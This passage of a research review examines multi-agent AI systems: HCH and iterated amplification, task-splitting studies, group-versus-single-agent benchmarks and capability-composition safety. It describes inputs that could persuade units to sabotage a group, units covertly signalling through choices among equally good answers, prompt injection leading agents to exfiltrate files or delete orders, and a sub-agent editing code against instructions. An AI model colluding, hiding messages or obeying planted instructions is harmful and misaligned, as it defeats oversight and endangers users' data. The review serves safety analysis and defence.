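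Like any nested group, HCH works only if the questions get smaller as they are passed down. A reader suggested that otherwise there might be a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to repeat it. Every copy would then give that answer because every other copy does. Christiano agreed that if the questions don't shrink, the definition allows more than one solution, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

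Suppose that every unit asks *b* questions and the tree has *d* levels, counting the top. The number of units is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ⁻¹ = (*b*ᵈ − 1)/(*b* − 1).

A tree with ten levels and ten questions per unit has 1,111,111,111 units. If each unit is a person who thinks for one day, their thinking adds up to about 3 million years, though the tree could finish in about ten days if everyone sent out all their questions at once. Christiano guessed that such a tree might start with no knowledge of calculus and work out general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. The reader who had proposed these numbers doubted it, because one day isn't enough for a person to become fluent in calculus.

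A tree of this size is also hard to check, because the bottom level alone has a billion questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats visiting every question as the brute-force method, and looks for ways AI systems can debate an answer so that a judge can leave most of the tree unexamined.

Iterated amplification trains a model to approximate HCH. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start with a person and an untrained model. The person splits a question into smaller ones, gives these to copies of the model and combines their replies. The model then learns to predict the combined answer without the person's help. At first the copies' replies are useless, so the model learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can handle easy questions, the person and the copies together can answer slightly harder ones,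 and the model learns those next. Each round needs only one level of the HCH tree, but after many rounds the model should approximate a very large team.

The method was tested on five artificial tasks. One was to find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 links. Another was to apply a fixed reshuffling of 64 items up to 64 times and say where one item ends up. This question can be split by asking where the item is after half the reshuffles, and then where an item starting from there would be after the other half. The model learned nearly as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas direct training used tens of millions of correct answers.

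A fixed program split up the tasks in these experiments, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real tasks. Iterated amplification also uses modular scaling to produce a single, monolithic model. Training discards the tree, and the finished model may solve the problem in a completely different way. Any safety benefit from being able to read the messages between units is therefore available only during training.

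Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which the units split up the task themselves. Some copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, along with a rule for combining the results. Other copies voted on the proposals, and the process repeated on each part up to a fixed depth. More votes improved the results. The system eventually got every product of two five-digit numbers right, and 95% of the products of two six-digit numbers. The trial was small and the task had an obvious way to divide it, but it shows that a weak model can do some of the planning that people did in the Hanoi experiment.

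Researchers have since applied recursion to more practical work. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long document outside the model. The model can write code to search the document, split it and call other models on the pieces. In the main tests, the top model was GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini. At depth 0 the top model can use code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can call them, and at greater depths the models it calls can also call others. The scores below are out of 100.

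| System | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Comparing pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored 0 on the research task because the documents did not fit into its context. Most of the improvement came from storing the text outside the context, since the system already scored 88.0 at depth 0, without recursion. Extra levels of recursion helped much more with comparing pairs, where the work grows with the square of the number of entries. They eventually hurt performance on the code questions. Recursion is useful for tasks that split into subtasks, but does little for those that mainly need a good search.

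Most of these results come from strong general models, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a small one, with 8 billion parameters, to work recursively. After only 1,000 training examples, it performed a median of 28% better than the original model. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) trains models to open a separate context for each subproblem and return only the answer. The active copy has access only to its own context, so the information available to each unit is bounded at every level of the tree.

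In principle, limiting how much each unit can think does not limit what such a tree can compute. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, considers people who have 15 minutes each. They can ask one another questions and pass on pointers, which are references to data that a person can hand over without opening. With enough people, these two abilities allow the group to carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. To limit the total work, Ought suggests giving each unit a budget of calls and taking its helpers' budgets out of its own, so that the whole tree can never exceed the budget at the top. The same rule would close the loophole in the bank's system, where an orchestrator could create new agents that each had their own $10.

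### Is a tree of trustworthy units trustworthy?

A tree with a billion units has a billion chances to go wrong. In *Universality and Security Amplification*, Christiano imagines a group made of copies of himself. He expects the copies to be corrigible, which here means they are honest, volunteer useful information, follow instructions and help correct mistakes. But he supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. The tree of 1.1 billion person-days described above would include about 1,100 such days.

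Christiano calls making such random lapses rarer "reliability amplification". The solution resembles MAKER's voting. If three copies answer every question and any two can overrule the third, a failure requires two copies to lapse on the same question. If lapses are independent, the chance of failure per question falls from 1 in a million to about 3 in a trillion, and the chance of even one failure in the whole tree is about 1 in 300. Christiano thinks reliability amplification is probably possible. But it is harder than counting votes on a Hanoi move, because two honest advisers may give different good answers, and the group has to recognise both as good.

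Redundancy does not protect a group against an input that reliably causes bad behaviour. Christiano calls such an input an attack, and his example is a clever argument that convinces him to sabotage the group. If ten copies of him read the same argument, all ten sabotage the group. Building a group that is harder to attack than its members is a separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

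He proposes preventing any one unit from seeing enough to be attacked. Suppose every question has a complexity, the simplest successful attack on one person has complexity *k*ᴬ, and people can break questions down until none is more complex than *k*⁰. If *k*⁰ is less than *k*ᴬ, a dangerous question reaches the units only in harmless pieces. The simplest successful attack on the group must then be more complex than *k*ᴬ, and building groups out of groups should increase that complexity again.

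Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it when choosing at random. If the probability of choosing a question *Q* is *μ*(*Q*), its complexity is −log *μ*(*Q*), so rare and contrived questions count as complex. A part such as "when did this happen?" could come from a huge number of larger questions, so it is common and therefore simple. If each question has 16 parts, his calculation requires that someone who sees one part have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the whole question. He says this can't be the right definition of complexity and expects a better one.

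He would feel fairly safe if the basic questions could be found in 100 million random tries, because testers could search that many for attacks. He would feel unsafe if finding them took 10³⁰ tries, and he doesn't know where between those two numbers attacks would begin.

Splitting work into small pieces also makes the group less capable. When no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may no longer know French and can only suggest looking in a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and hopes that the group could still learn what it needs from outside. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* raises a more general objection, that his answer to each difficulty seems to make some other difficulty worse. The size of the pieces is one example, since smaller pieces are safer to read but leave out more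 of what a unit needs to know.

Christiano says that a group need not be corrigible even if every member is. For example, one unit might answer the question "What does the user want?" and another might work out which behaviour best serves those wants. Each task is harmless alone, but together they produce a system that pursues its own estimate of the user's values, whether or not the user agrees. He also worries that the group may favour ideas that are good at spreading from unit to unit, and that some of these could come to act like agents with aims of their own. He hopes that reliability and security amplification would deal with the spreading ideas, but thinks that avoiding the accidental pursuit of goals requires a better theory.

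In the terms used earlier, corrigibility is not a compositional property. Ought describes a similar problem with ordinary mistakes. Every person in the tree may act sensibly given what they can see, and the answer may still be wrong for a reason that is visible only when looking at the whole tree. Ought suggests letting units inspect a record of the whole tree, but they would have to study that in small pieces too, so the same difficulty arises.

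### Does splitting work into tiny steps make AI safer?

Meyerson and colleagues conclude that splitting tasks into very small pieces could reduce the risk of uncontrollable superintelligence while providing many of its benefits. They argue that a unit with one tiny job needs to see and affect very little, so it should be easier to isolate and audit. Units that run independently also have less opportunity to collude. And if small models can do most of the work, developers may not need the more powerful models in which harmful behaviour is more likely.

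The experiment measured accuracy and cost on a harmless puzzle, and the million correct moves are evidence that the units followed their instructions on it. The experiment had no dangerous task, no unit with a reason to cause harm and no attempt at collusion, so it cannot show that MAKER reduces any of these risks.

Some of the argument follows from the design. A Hanoi unit has no tools, and its only output is a move and a list of disk positions. Only one answer is right, so a unit that hid a message in its answer would have to give a wrong one, and the other units would normally outvote it. But in a task where a step has 16 equally good answers, a unit can convey 4 bits of information by its choice among them, and no checker would find anything wrong. Units may not even need messages to collude, since copies of one model can independently make the same harmful choice and win the vote.

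The claim about superintelligence is weaker still. The units stayed harmless partly because people had written the plan and knew what the million steps were for. A unit that sees only one step usually cannot tell whether the whole plan is harmful, so it has no basis for refusing. In the multiplication trial, models also made the plan. The safety of that system would depend on how they divided the task, which checking each small step would not reveal.

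## When does a single model do better, and will developers keep the units small?

MAKER showed that many small units can finish a job that one of them can't finish alone. A developer choosing between designs also has to ask whether a single model would do better with the same budget. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled comparison and found that the answer depends heavily on the task.

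### Equal budgets, very different results

They used nine models from the AI companies OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI. On each benchmark, a model worked either as a single agent or as a group in one of four arrangements:

- Independent agents do not communicate, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- Centralised agents report to an orchestrator, which assigns the work and checks it.
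- Decentralised agents debate with one another to reach agreement.
- Hybrid groups have an orchestrator, but the agents can also message one another.

One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. All used the same tools and prompts and averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

| Benchmark | Single agent's average score | Relative change with a group |
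|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | −19% (centralised), +2% (independent) |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |
| WorkBench (common business tasks) | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |

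Using a group of agents lowered scores by an average of 0.3% across all the benchmarks, but results varied widely. An orchestrator raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%, while independent agents lowered the PlanCraft score from 56.8% to 17.0%, a relative drop of 70.0%.

One PlanCraft task is to build a wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall, all in three turns. A centralised group had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. The finance tasks are much easier to divide. One agent can follow the regulatory news while another reads company filings, and neither has to wait for the other.

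Groups also use part of a fixed token budget for messages between agents. Centralised groups averaged 27.7 turns and single agents averaged 7.2, so a budget of 4,800 tokens allows about 170 tokens per turn for a group and about 670 for a single agent.

### How much the statistics support

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops paying once a single agent scores above about 45%. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that estimates how much each factor contributes to the score. The relevant part is

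score = … + 0.250 *P* + 0.040 *A* − 0.236 *P* × *A* + …,

where *P* is the single agent's score and *A* is the logarithm of one plus the number of agents, both in standard deviations from their averages. Raising *A* by one unit changes the score by 0.040 − 0.236 *P*. This turns negative when *P* is more than 0.040/0.236 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to a score of about 45%.

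The threshold is very uncertain. The 0.040 estimate is not statistically different from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. That uncertainty alone means the threshold could be anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

They call this effect their most robust finding, but the coefficient that holds up best in their stricter checks is 0.250, which shows only that groups tend to do well where single agents do well. They treat the coefficient for falling returns, −0.236, as only a directional pattern once they account for having just six benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench provide somewhat better support, since the 45% rule held there for 15 of 16 pairings of model and benchmark. The rule seems reasonable as a rough guide, though WorkBench is a partial exception.

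The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents with a central checker, estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how many more answers are wrong. By the study's average success rates, independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, groups with a central checker 53.7% and single agents 53.4%, so independent groups failed only about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Part of the difference came from the study's design, which gave the independent groups no step that could catch a mistake.

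In the regression, error amplification has no significant effect of its own (*p* = 0.658), but its interaction with the single agent's score is significant (*p* = 0.022). Each of the five arrangements has only one amplification value for all six benchmarks, so the regression cannot easily separate amplification from the other differences between arrangements. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 therefore do not measure how much safer an orchestrator makes a group.

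The whole formula has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it. A much simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The full formula is more useful for choosing an arrangement. It picked the best of the five in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice.

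### Tests with newer models

The models in that study date from 2025, and 4,800 tokens is very little for agents that now work for hours. Later tests suggest that groups help most when the material does not fit into one model's context. *OrchBench* (2026) simulates the execution of plans for dividing up work. When the context limit rose from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, the groups' average advantage in quality fell from 0.302 to 0.007. At the higher limit, groups did worse than a single agent in 82% of model-problem pairings. They kept a clear lead only on problems with 100 subtasks, where a single agent had to compress its working notes 240 times on average. Some current models accept up to a million tokens, so tasks probably have to be larger now before a group helps.

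*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for questions that need several steps of reasoning. With equal budgets of thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat five kinds of multi-agent system, unless the single agents' ability to use their context had deteriorated enough.

A simple mathematical argument supports this. Suppose a helper reads some material *x* and passes on a summary *m* = *g*(*x*). Anyone who has *x* can work out *m*, so a model with all the material can in principle decide at least as well as one with only the summary. The group's advantage must come from something else, such as working in parallel or sparing a model that handles long material badly from having to read it all.

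Extra spending doesn't seem to explain every gain, however. *SwarmBench* let a single agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 keep revising its work until it had spent as much as a swarm. Revising improved the agent's results on most of the four tasks, but the paper still attributes part of the swarm's advantage to how the swarm organised its work.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) compared eight 2026 models on 166 workplace tasks, with and without the option of delegating to specialised sub-agents. Delegation raised the cost for nearly all of them, by up to $4.20 per task for GPT-5.6-Sol. Qwen3.8-Max solved 10.2 percentage points more tasks for an extra $1.00 per task, and Kimi K3 made the same gain while saving $0.40. But on the tasks GPT-5.6-Sol chose to delegate, its success rate was about 26% lower than when it worked alone. Claude Sonnet 5's was about 15% lower on the tasks it chose to delegate.

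Every model in this comparison ran in Kimi Code, which is made by the same company as Kimi K3, and this may have favoured Kimi K3. Delegation also doesn't explain all the gains, because in 305 of the 625 cases where the system with sub-agents did better, the main agent solved the task without using any.

Better planning might not make delegation cheap either. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash an ideal plan for each task, and it followed the plans closely. On the tasks it delegated, it solved about as many as a single agent did. When it succeeded, it took about 13% fewer sequential steps than the single agent but cost about 3.2 times as much. The benefit was speed, which some users will be willing to pay for.

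Weak models may gain more than strong ones from working together. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tested copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Going from one agent to sixteen raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 38.1% to 65.3%, with large gains on two other benchmarks. But in *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026), GPT-6.1-Sol working alone answered 193 of 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly (96.5%). The two tests may have used different tools and question samples, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that sixteen copies of the small model were no substitute for one of the most capable models available.

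### Large teams at work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and shared what they learned on a forum. A second set of agents searched independently, each in an assigned part of the code. The coordinated agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 10 per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 3 per million.

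Coordination did not clearly make the search itself more efficient. The independent agents had instructions to look in the core code, but about half of the 266 flaws lay outside it. Within the core code, the two methods seemed to find flaws at a comparable rate per token. The coordinated agents could choose where to search, so the test can't separate the effect of that freedom from the effect of communication. Both methods used many copies of a frontier model, so the test doesn't show how a single agent or a team of small models would have done.

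Writing software together is harder, because one agent's changes can break another's. In a different test, teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes to the shared code, but few were accepted. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models tested, only Claude Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a lot of work on shared files. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

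Keeping to separate files keeps the links between units weak, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. But each agent was still a strong general model with its own computer, so it could have done far more than its share of the work required.

Like the swarms described earlier, commercial systems often consist mostly of general models rather than bounded ones. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a trained orchestrator that assigns work to a pool of frontier models and presents the whole group to customers as one model. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, also runs its main sub-agents on a frontier model by default. Gu and Lin found that GPT-6.1-Sol started sub-agents on 98% of tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, and that these sub-agents accounted for 53% of its cost.

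### Why units may grow or merge

The writer Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that limited AI systems would lose out to freer ones. In the essay, a tool only provides information for people to act on, while an agent acts by itself. Companies would prefer agents partly because people are slow. If a person takes up a fraction *f* of the time for each decision, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*f* times as fast. A person who takes up half the time therefore limits the gain to a factor of two, however fast the AI becomes.

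Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiments to run should learn more than one that can only use the data it is given. Since an agent can choose not to act, it should do at least as well as a tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when not to act.

The essay is about freedom to act rather than size, and a small model can be an agent too. But its reasoning also applies to other bounds. A permission check between two units also takes time, and a unit with access to everything can ignore whatever it doesn't need. A company that considers only performance would therefore see each bound as a drawback. This assumes that extra ability and access cost nothing, but a frontier model is expensive to run.

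Splitting up information can also lead a group to the wrong decision. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and each decisive fact was known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A developer who sees this may well give every unit all the facts, which removes the bound on what each unit knows.

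Units may also merge during training. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes building teacher models for several fields, such as coding and scientific reasoning, and then fusing their skills into a single model that can divide and delegate work. An earlier model from the same project has 35 billion parameters but matched or beat models with a trillion on several benchmarks. If small models can be this general, developers have less reason to build a separate specialist for each job. The units could then stay small and still do many kinds of work.

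Hyland and colleagues acknowledge most of these pressures. They accept that monolithic systems are more efficient for many tasks and that companies have strong incentives to build one product that serves many uses and centralises data. Bounded groups also need shared standards, which no single company has much reason to develop.

### Why units may stay small

Cost is the most immediate pressure toward smaller models. An agent rereads its growing context at every step, so a frontier model becomes expensive even when it is only running tests or looking for a file. Belcak and colleagues argued in 2025 that small models suit much of this work. Gu and Lin tested the idea by leaving a frontier model in charge and moving its sub-agents to a small model on local hardware. They also wrote a short instruction telling the frontier model to delegate investigation and testing but write the code itself.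 These are the results for 50 DeepSWE tasks with GPT-6.1-Sol in charge.

| Model running the sub-agents | Instruction given? | Tasks solved | Cost of GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | No | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | No | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5 (2 billion parameters) | No | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | Yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion parameters) | Yes | 29 | 33% |
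| MiniCPM5 (2 billion parameters) | Yes | 30 | 34% |

With the instruction, small helpers cut the frontier model's cost by two thirds and lost no tasks, but the median job took 38 minutes with Qwen3.8 instead of 25. Paying for Qwen3.8 at commercial prices would bring the total to 38% of the original cost. Strong helpers solved a few more tasks, but with only 50 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

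The small models could not have replaced the frontier model. Working alone on 30 of these tasks, Qwen3.8 solved 5 and MiniCPM5 solved none. The savings also depend on how the frontier model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans more before it starts and does less of the routine work itself, so its cost fell only to 69%.

For safety, the sub-agents' permissions matter more than their price. They had Claude Code's default tools, which include file editing. The instruction reserved code changes for the frontier model, yet MiniCPM5 edited source files in 9 of 50 runs. The sub-agents were small because of cost, but nobody had properly bounded them. A developer could give them read-only permissions and keep the saving, but saving money is not in itself a reason to do so.

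Privacy gives companies a more direct reason to keep units bounded. As Hyland and colleagues point out, a unit with one narrow task needs only the data for that task, so organisations can each run their own units and keep control of their records. A hospital might let an outside agent query its records unit for the number of patients who had a certain illness, without revealing any names. They also argue that specialists are easier to update, since teaching a general model new skills can damage old ones. A company can train a specialist on its own data without changing the other units.

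These pressures will affect some units more than others. Routine and confidential jobs are good candidates for small units, but the unit that decides what the others should do is much harder to keep small.

### Can the orchestrator be bounded too?

In Delegent, for example, the helpers are small, but the frontier model plans the work, reads their reports, decides which findings to accept and writes the final answer. Hyland and colleagues suggest keeping such an orchestrator from becoming a new monolith by giving it a narrow mandate to route tasks under published rules, using several orchestrators that check one another, and referring safety-critical decisions to people.

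Routing is easy when the choices are few and clear. Gu and Lin had GPT-6.1-Sol classify 869 tasks as coding or search, and it got all of them right, for about $0.0005 per task. A much smaller model might be able to do this too, without seeing any of the files.

Deciding how to split an unfamiliar task is much harder. Ding and colleagues' annotators marked 77 tasks as not worth delegating, but GPT-5.6-Sol delegated 93.5% of them. Kimi K3 made the opposite mistake and handled alone about half of the tasks the annotators thought it should delegate. On a score that rewards using the right sub-agents and penalises unnecessary ones, the best model reached only 51.1%. Some of these results may reflect reasonable disagreement with the annotators. But these were strong models with access to the whole task, and an orchestrator with less information would presumably do worse.

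Checking the results also brings information back to the centre. Although Delegent's helpers return only short reports, the amount of tool output reaching the orchestrator, a frontier model, fell by only 11 to 12% on DeepSWE. The orchestrator is told that reports can be wrong and that it should check any fact its fix depends on. An orchestrator that cannot look at the evidence must either trust its helpers or use a separate checker, which then needs access to the evidence.

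There is some evidence that the orchestrator can at least be less capable than its helpers. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong helpers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak helpers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. Gu and Lin also report that Samway and colleagues (2026) found cheap models worthwhile as planners for coding teams but not as the agents that write the code. Delegent instead pairs a strong orchestrator with weaker helpers, which works because the orchestrator writes the code itself. In each case a strong general model does the hardest part of the job. With a weaker orchestrator, that strong model becomes a helper, and it may be easier to restrict because it no longer directs the others.

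Another option is to have no orchestrator. *Agensh* (2026) describes a system of up to 1,024 agents that organise themselves, and argues that a central orchestrator's capacity limits how well large groups can cooperate. This removes the single point of control, but the agents need to know what the others are doing, and developers would have no single component to limit.

The orchestrator is probably easier to bound when the work is repeated. Hyland and colleagues suggest that a group could use general reasoning to solve a problem once, then turn the solution into a reusable skill for narrow agents. The bank could have a general model design the procedure for its company reports and have people check it. An ordinary program could then send filings to the reader and figures to the calculator for all 300 companies, much as a program passed positions between MAKER's units. This program would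 need no knowledge of finance or access to the web.

That works until a client asks why one company's profits fell, because the bank has no procedure for answering that question. The answer may require combining the filings, the news and the calculations in ways nobody planned, and developers will be most tempted to give one model everything for this kind of work.

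## Can harmless parts add up to a dangerous capability?

Suppose the bank instead uses three separate agents, one for client files, one for incoming messages and one for outgoing email. No agent can do much harm alone, but the group still has every permission that a single model would have had. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models such groups mathematically and proves that checking each part separately cannot, in general, establish that the whole is safe.

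### Capabilities, rules and what they reach

The model represents each capability as a point. A capability can be a tool, a permission, an AI model or anything else that lets a system do something. Rules connect the points. A rule *S* → *v* gives a system the capability *v* once it has every capability in the set of preconditions *S*.

Spera's running example is a travel assistant with twelve capabilities. Under one rule, understanding the customer's request is enough to allow a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. Under another, the assistant can find the best price only if it has both searches and the customer's profile.

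The closure of a starting set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything it makes possible. We can compute it by adding the result of every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and repeating until nothing new appears. If the travel assistant starts with the request and the profile, five rounds add the other ten capabilities, including booking the flight. With the request alone, it gains only the two searches and the visa check, and with the profile alone, it gains nothing.

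A developer also chooses a set *F* of forbidden capabilities, and a set *A* counts as safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them. Spera's theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three points, *u₁*, *u₂* and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, {*u₁*, *u₂*} → *f*. Then

cl({*u₁*}) = {*u₁*}, which is safe;

cl({*u₂*}) = {*u₂*}, which is safe;

cl({*u₁*, *u₂*}) = {*u₁*, *u₂*, *f*}, which is unsafe.

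Safety in this sense is therefore not compositional. The failure depends on the rule having more than one precondition. If every rule had just one, you could trace any capability of the combined system back to a single starting point in one of the two original sets. If that capability were forbidden, that set could have reached it alone. So two safe sets would always have a safe union, and checking each one separately would be enough.

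### Three permissions in one office

The programmer Simon Willison describes a practical case with three preconditions in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, which is the combination that Hyland and colleagues warned against. Untrusted content is dangerous because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions planted in the text it reads, a problem that Willison named prompt injection. He worries particularly about users who mix tools from different suppliers, since no supplier can then prevent the combination.

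Imagine an office that gives these permissions to three agents. The records agent can open client files, the inbox agent reads email from strangers, and the dispatch agent can send email to any address. Suppose that connected agents pass text to one another freely, so that a group has all of its members' permissions. The only rule is

{private data, untrusted text, sending} → theft of data by an outsider.

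| Agents connected | Missing permission | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records and inbox | Sending | A planted instruction may reach the files, but nothing can leave the office |
| Records and dispatch | Untrusted text | No stranger can plant an instruction |
| Inbox and dispatch | Private data | There are no client files to steal |
| All three | None | An outsider can steal the files |

A tester who checks each agent and then each pair gets six passes. The trio still fails.

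Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a single agent, which should have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it. An email assistant could meet this limit by reading only messages from trusted senders, by working without private data, or by sending messages only when the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Each of these restrictions removes one property, whereas dividing the permissions among connected agents, as the office does, leaves all three in the system. Willison has also described a 2025 demonstration against a commercial coding tool in which a separate browser sub-agent provided the means of sending data out.

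The pairs in the table are safe only against theft. Meta's third property covers changing things as well as sending messages. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, a planted instruction might lead it to delete an order. Meta also warns that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, or against a user who approves a warning without thinking.

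We can add Willison's objection to the model by giving the office a filing agent that can alter its records and adding the rule {untrusted text, altering records} → damage by an outsider. The office then has two minimal unsafe sets, meaning unsafe sets that become safe if any one member is removed. One is the original three permissions, and the other is {untrusted text, altering records}.

Under Spera's criterion, a group of agents, which he calls a coalition, is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. A larger group can therefore be safe when a smaller one is not. Under these two rules, the records, dispatch and filing agents can work together safely, but the inbox and filing agents cannot. The office can also use the criterion to compare possible changes. Restricting the inbox agent to trusted senders would break both dangerous combinations, whereas taking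 away the dispatch agent's email would break only one.

### How many groups would a tester have to check?

The number of groups of size *k* among *n* components is *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), which grows very quickly. With 50 components and one minute per test, testing every group of a given size would take this long:

| Group size | Number of groups | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | About 20 hours |
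| 3 | 19,600 | About 14 days |
| 4 | 230,300 | About 160 days |

Running all of these tests would still miss a danger that needs five components. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible groups in total, so nobody could test them all.

In Spera's model, adding a capability never stops a rule from firing, so every subset of a safe set is also safe. If all 50 components passed a test together, no smaller group would need its own test.

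If the full set fails, 50 more tests are enough to find one minimal unsafe set. The tester removes each component in turn, leaves it out if the remaining set is still unsafe, and puts it back otherwise. In the office, this would leave three agents that together allow the theft, or the two that allow the damage. After fixing that problem, the tester can test the full set again.

Each test in the model is a fast calculation on the list of rules. With *n* capabilities and *m* rules that have at most *k* preconditions each, finding the closure takes time proportional to *n* + *mk*. For 1,000 capabilities and 10,000 rules with four preconditions each, that is roughly 41,000 basic steps. Spera also proves that detecting whether joint preconditions produce anything new is P-complete, so one computer can find the answer quickly, but sharing the work among many computers probably wouldn't make it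 much faster.

Another of the complexity results can't be right as stated. Spera says deciding whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast method exists unless a widely believed conjecture is false. But one fast method is to compute the closure of the whole set, then compute it again with each member removed in turn. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven quick calculations. Spera's follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), repeats the claim.

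Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can be hard because there may be too many. Suppose a harmful act needs 25 ingredients and a system has 50 components, two that can supply each ingredient. Choosing one component for each ingredient gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, minimal unsafe sets. Spera suggests preparing the full list in advance so that later checks are quick. For a system like this, it would be quicker to calculate the closure of whichever group someone wants to use instead.

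The follow-up paper also shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, a logic language that database researchers have studied for decades. Developers can therefore use existing methods to update an analysis when a system gains a tool or a rule, without starting again.

### How common are these combinations?

Spera looked for joint preconditions in 900 records of AI systems using several tools, from two public collections of ordinary tasks. They appeared in 42.6% of the records (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), with 47.4% in one collection and 36.5% in the other. An automatic rule identified many of the dependencies, and two people checked a 10% sample. Spera planned to repeat the work on two more collections but had no results from them yet.

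This is good evidence that joint preconditions are common in useful work, but it doesn't show that 42.6% of the systems were dangerous, because a joint precondition is harmless when its result is harmless. For example, finding the best price for a trip may require a profile and two searches, and the result is what the customer wanted. A case matches the theorem only if the result is forbidden and each unit that supplies a precondition is safe alone.

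In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills are packages of instructions and programs that users add to an agent. An automatic scanner recorded which of eight capabilities each skill had, such as reading files or sending data over a network, then checked for ten forbidden combinations. Of 1,520 skills, 651 passed on their own. The scanner flagged 47,075 (22.25%) of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills.

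Most of the flags were false alarms. The scanner could react to a word in a skill's description even if the skill didn't do what the word suggested. Two AI models and then a person checked 200 flags, each of which matched a pair of skills to a forbidden combination. From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that 18.2% of all flags were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%). The most common flag was for one skill that read files and another that could send data out, but only 2 of the 20 examples in the sample were real risks.

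Some pairs matched several forbidden combinations, so the share of risky pairs is harder to estimate. It is about 4% if the matches for a given pair tend to be right or wrong together, and the same sample implies a maximum of about 6.8%. Even at 4%, someone who installed ten safe skills at random would have about 1.8 risky pairs on average, because ten skills make 45 pairs. But people don't choose skills at random, and the study did not measure which ones they install together.

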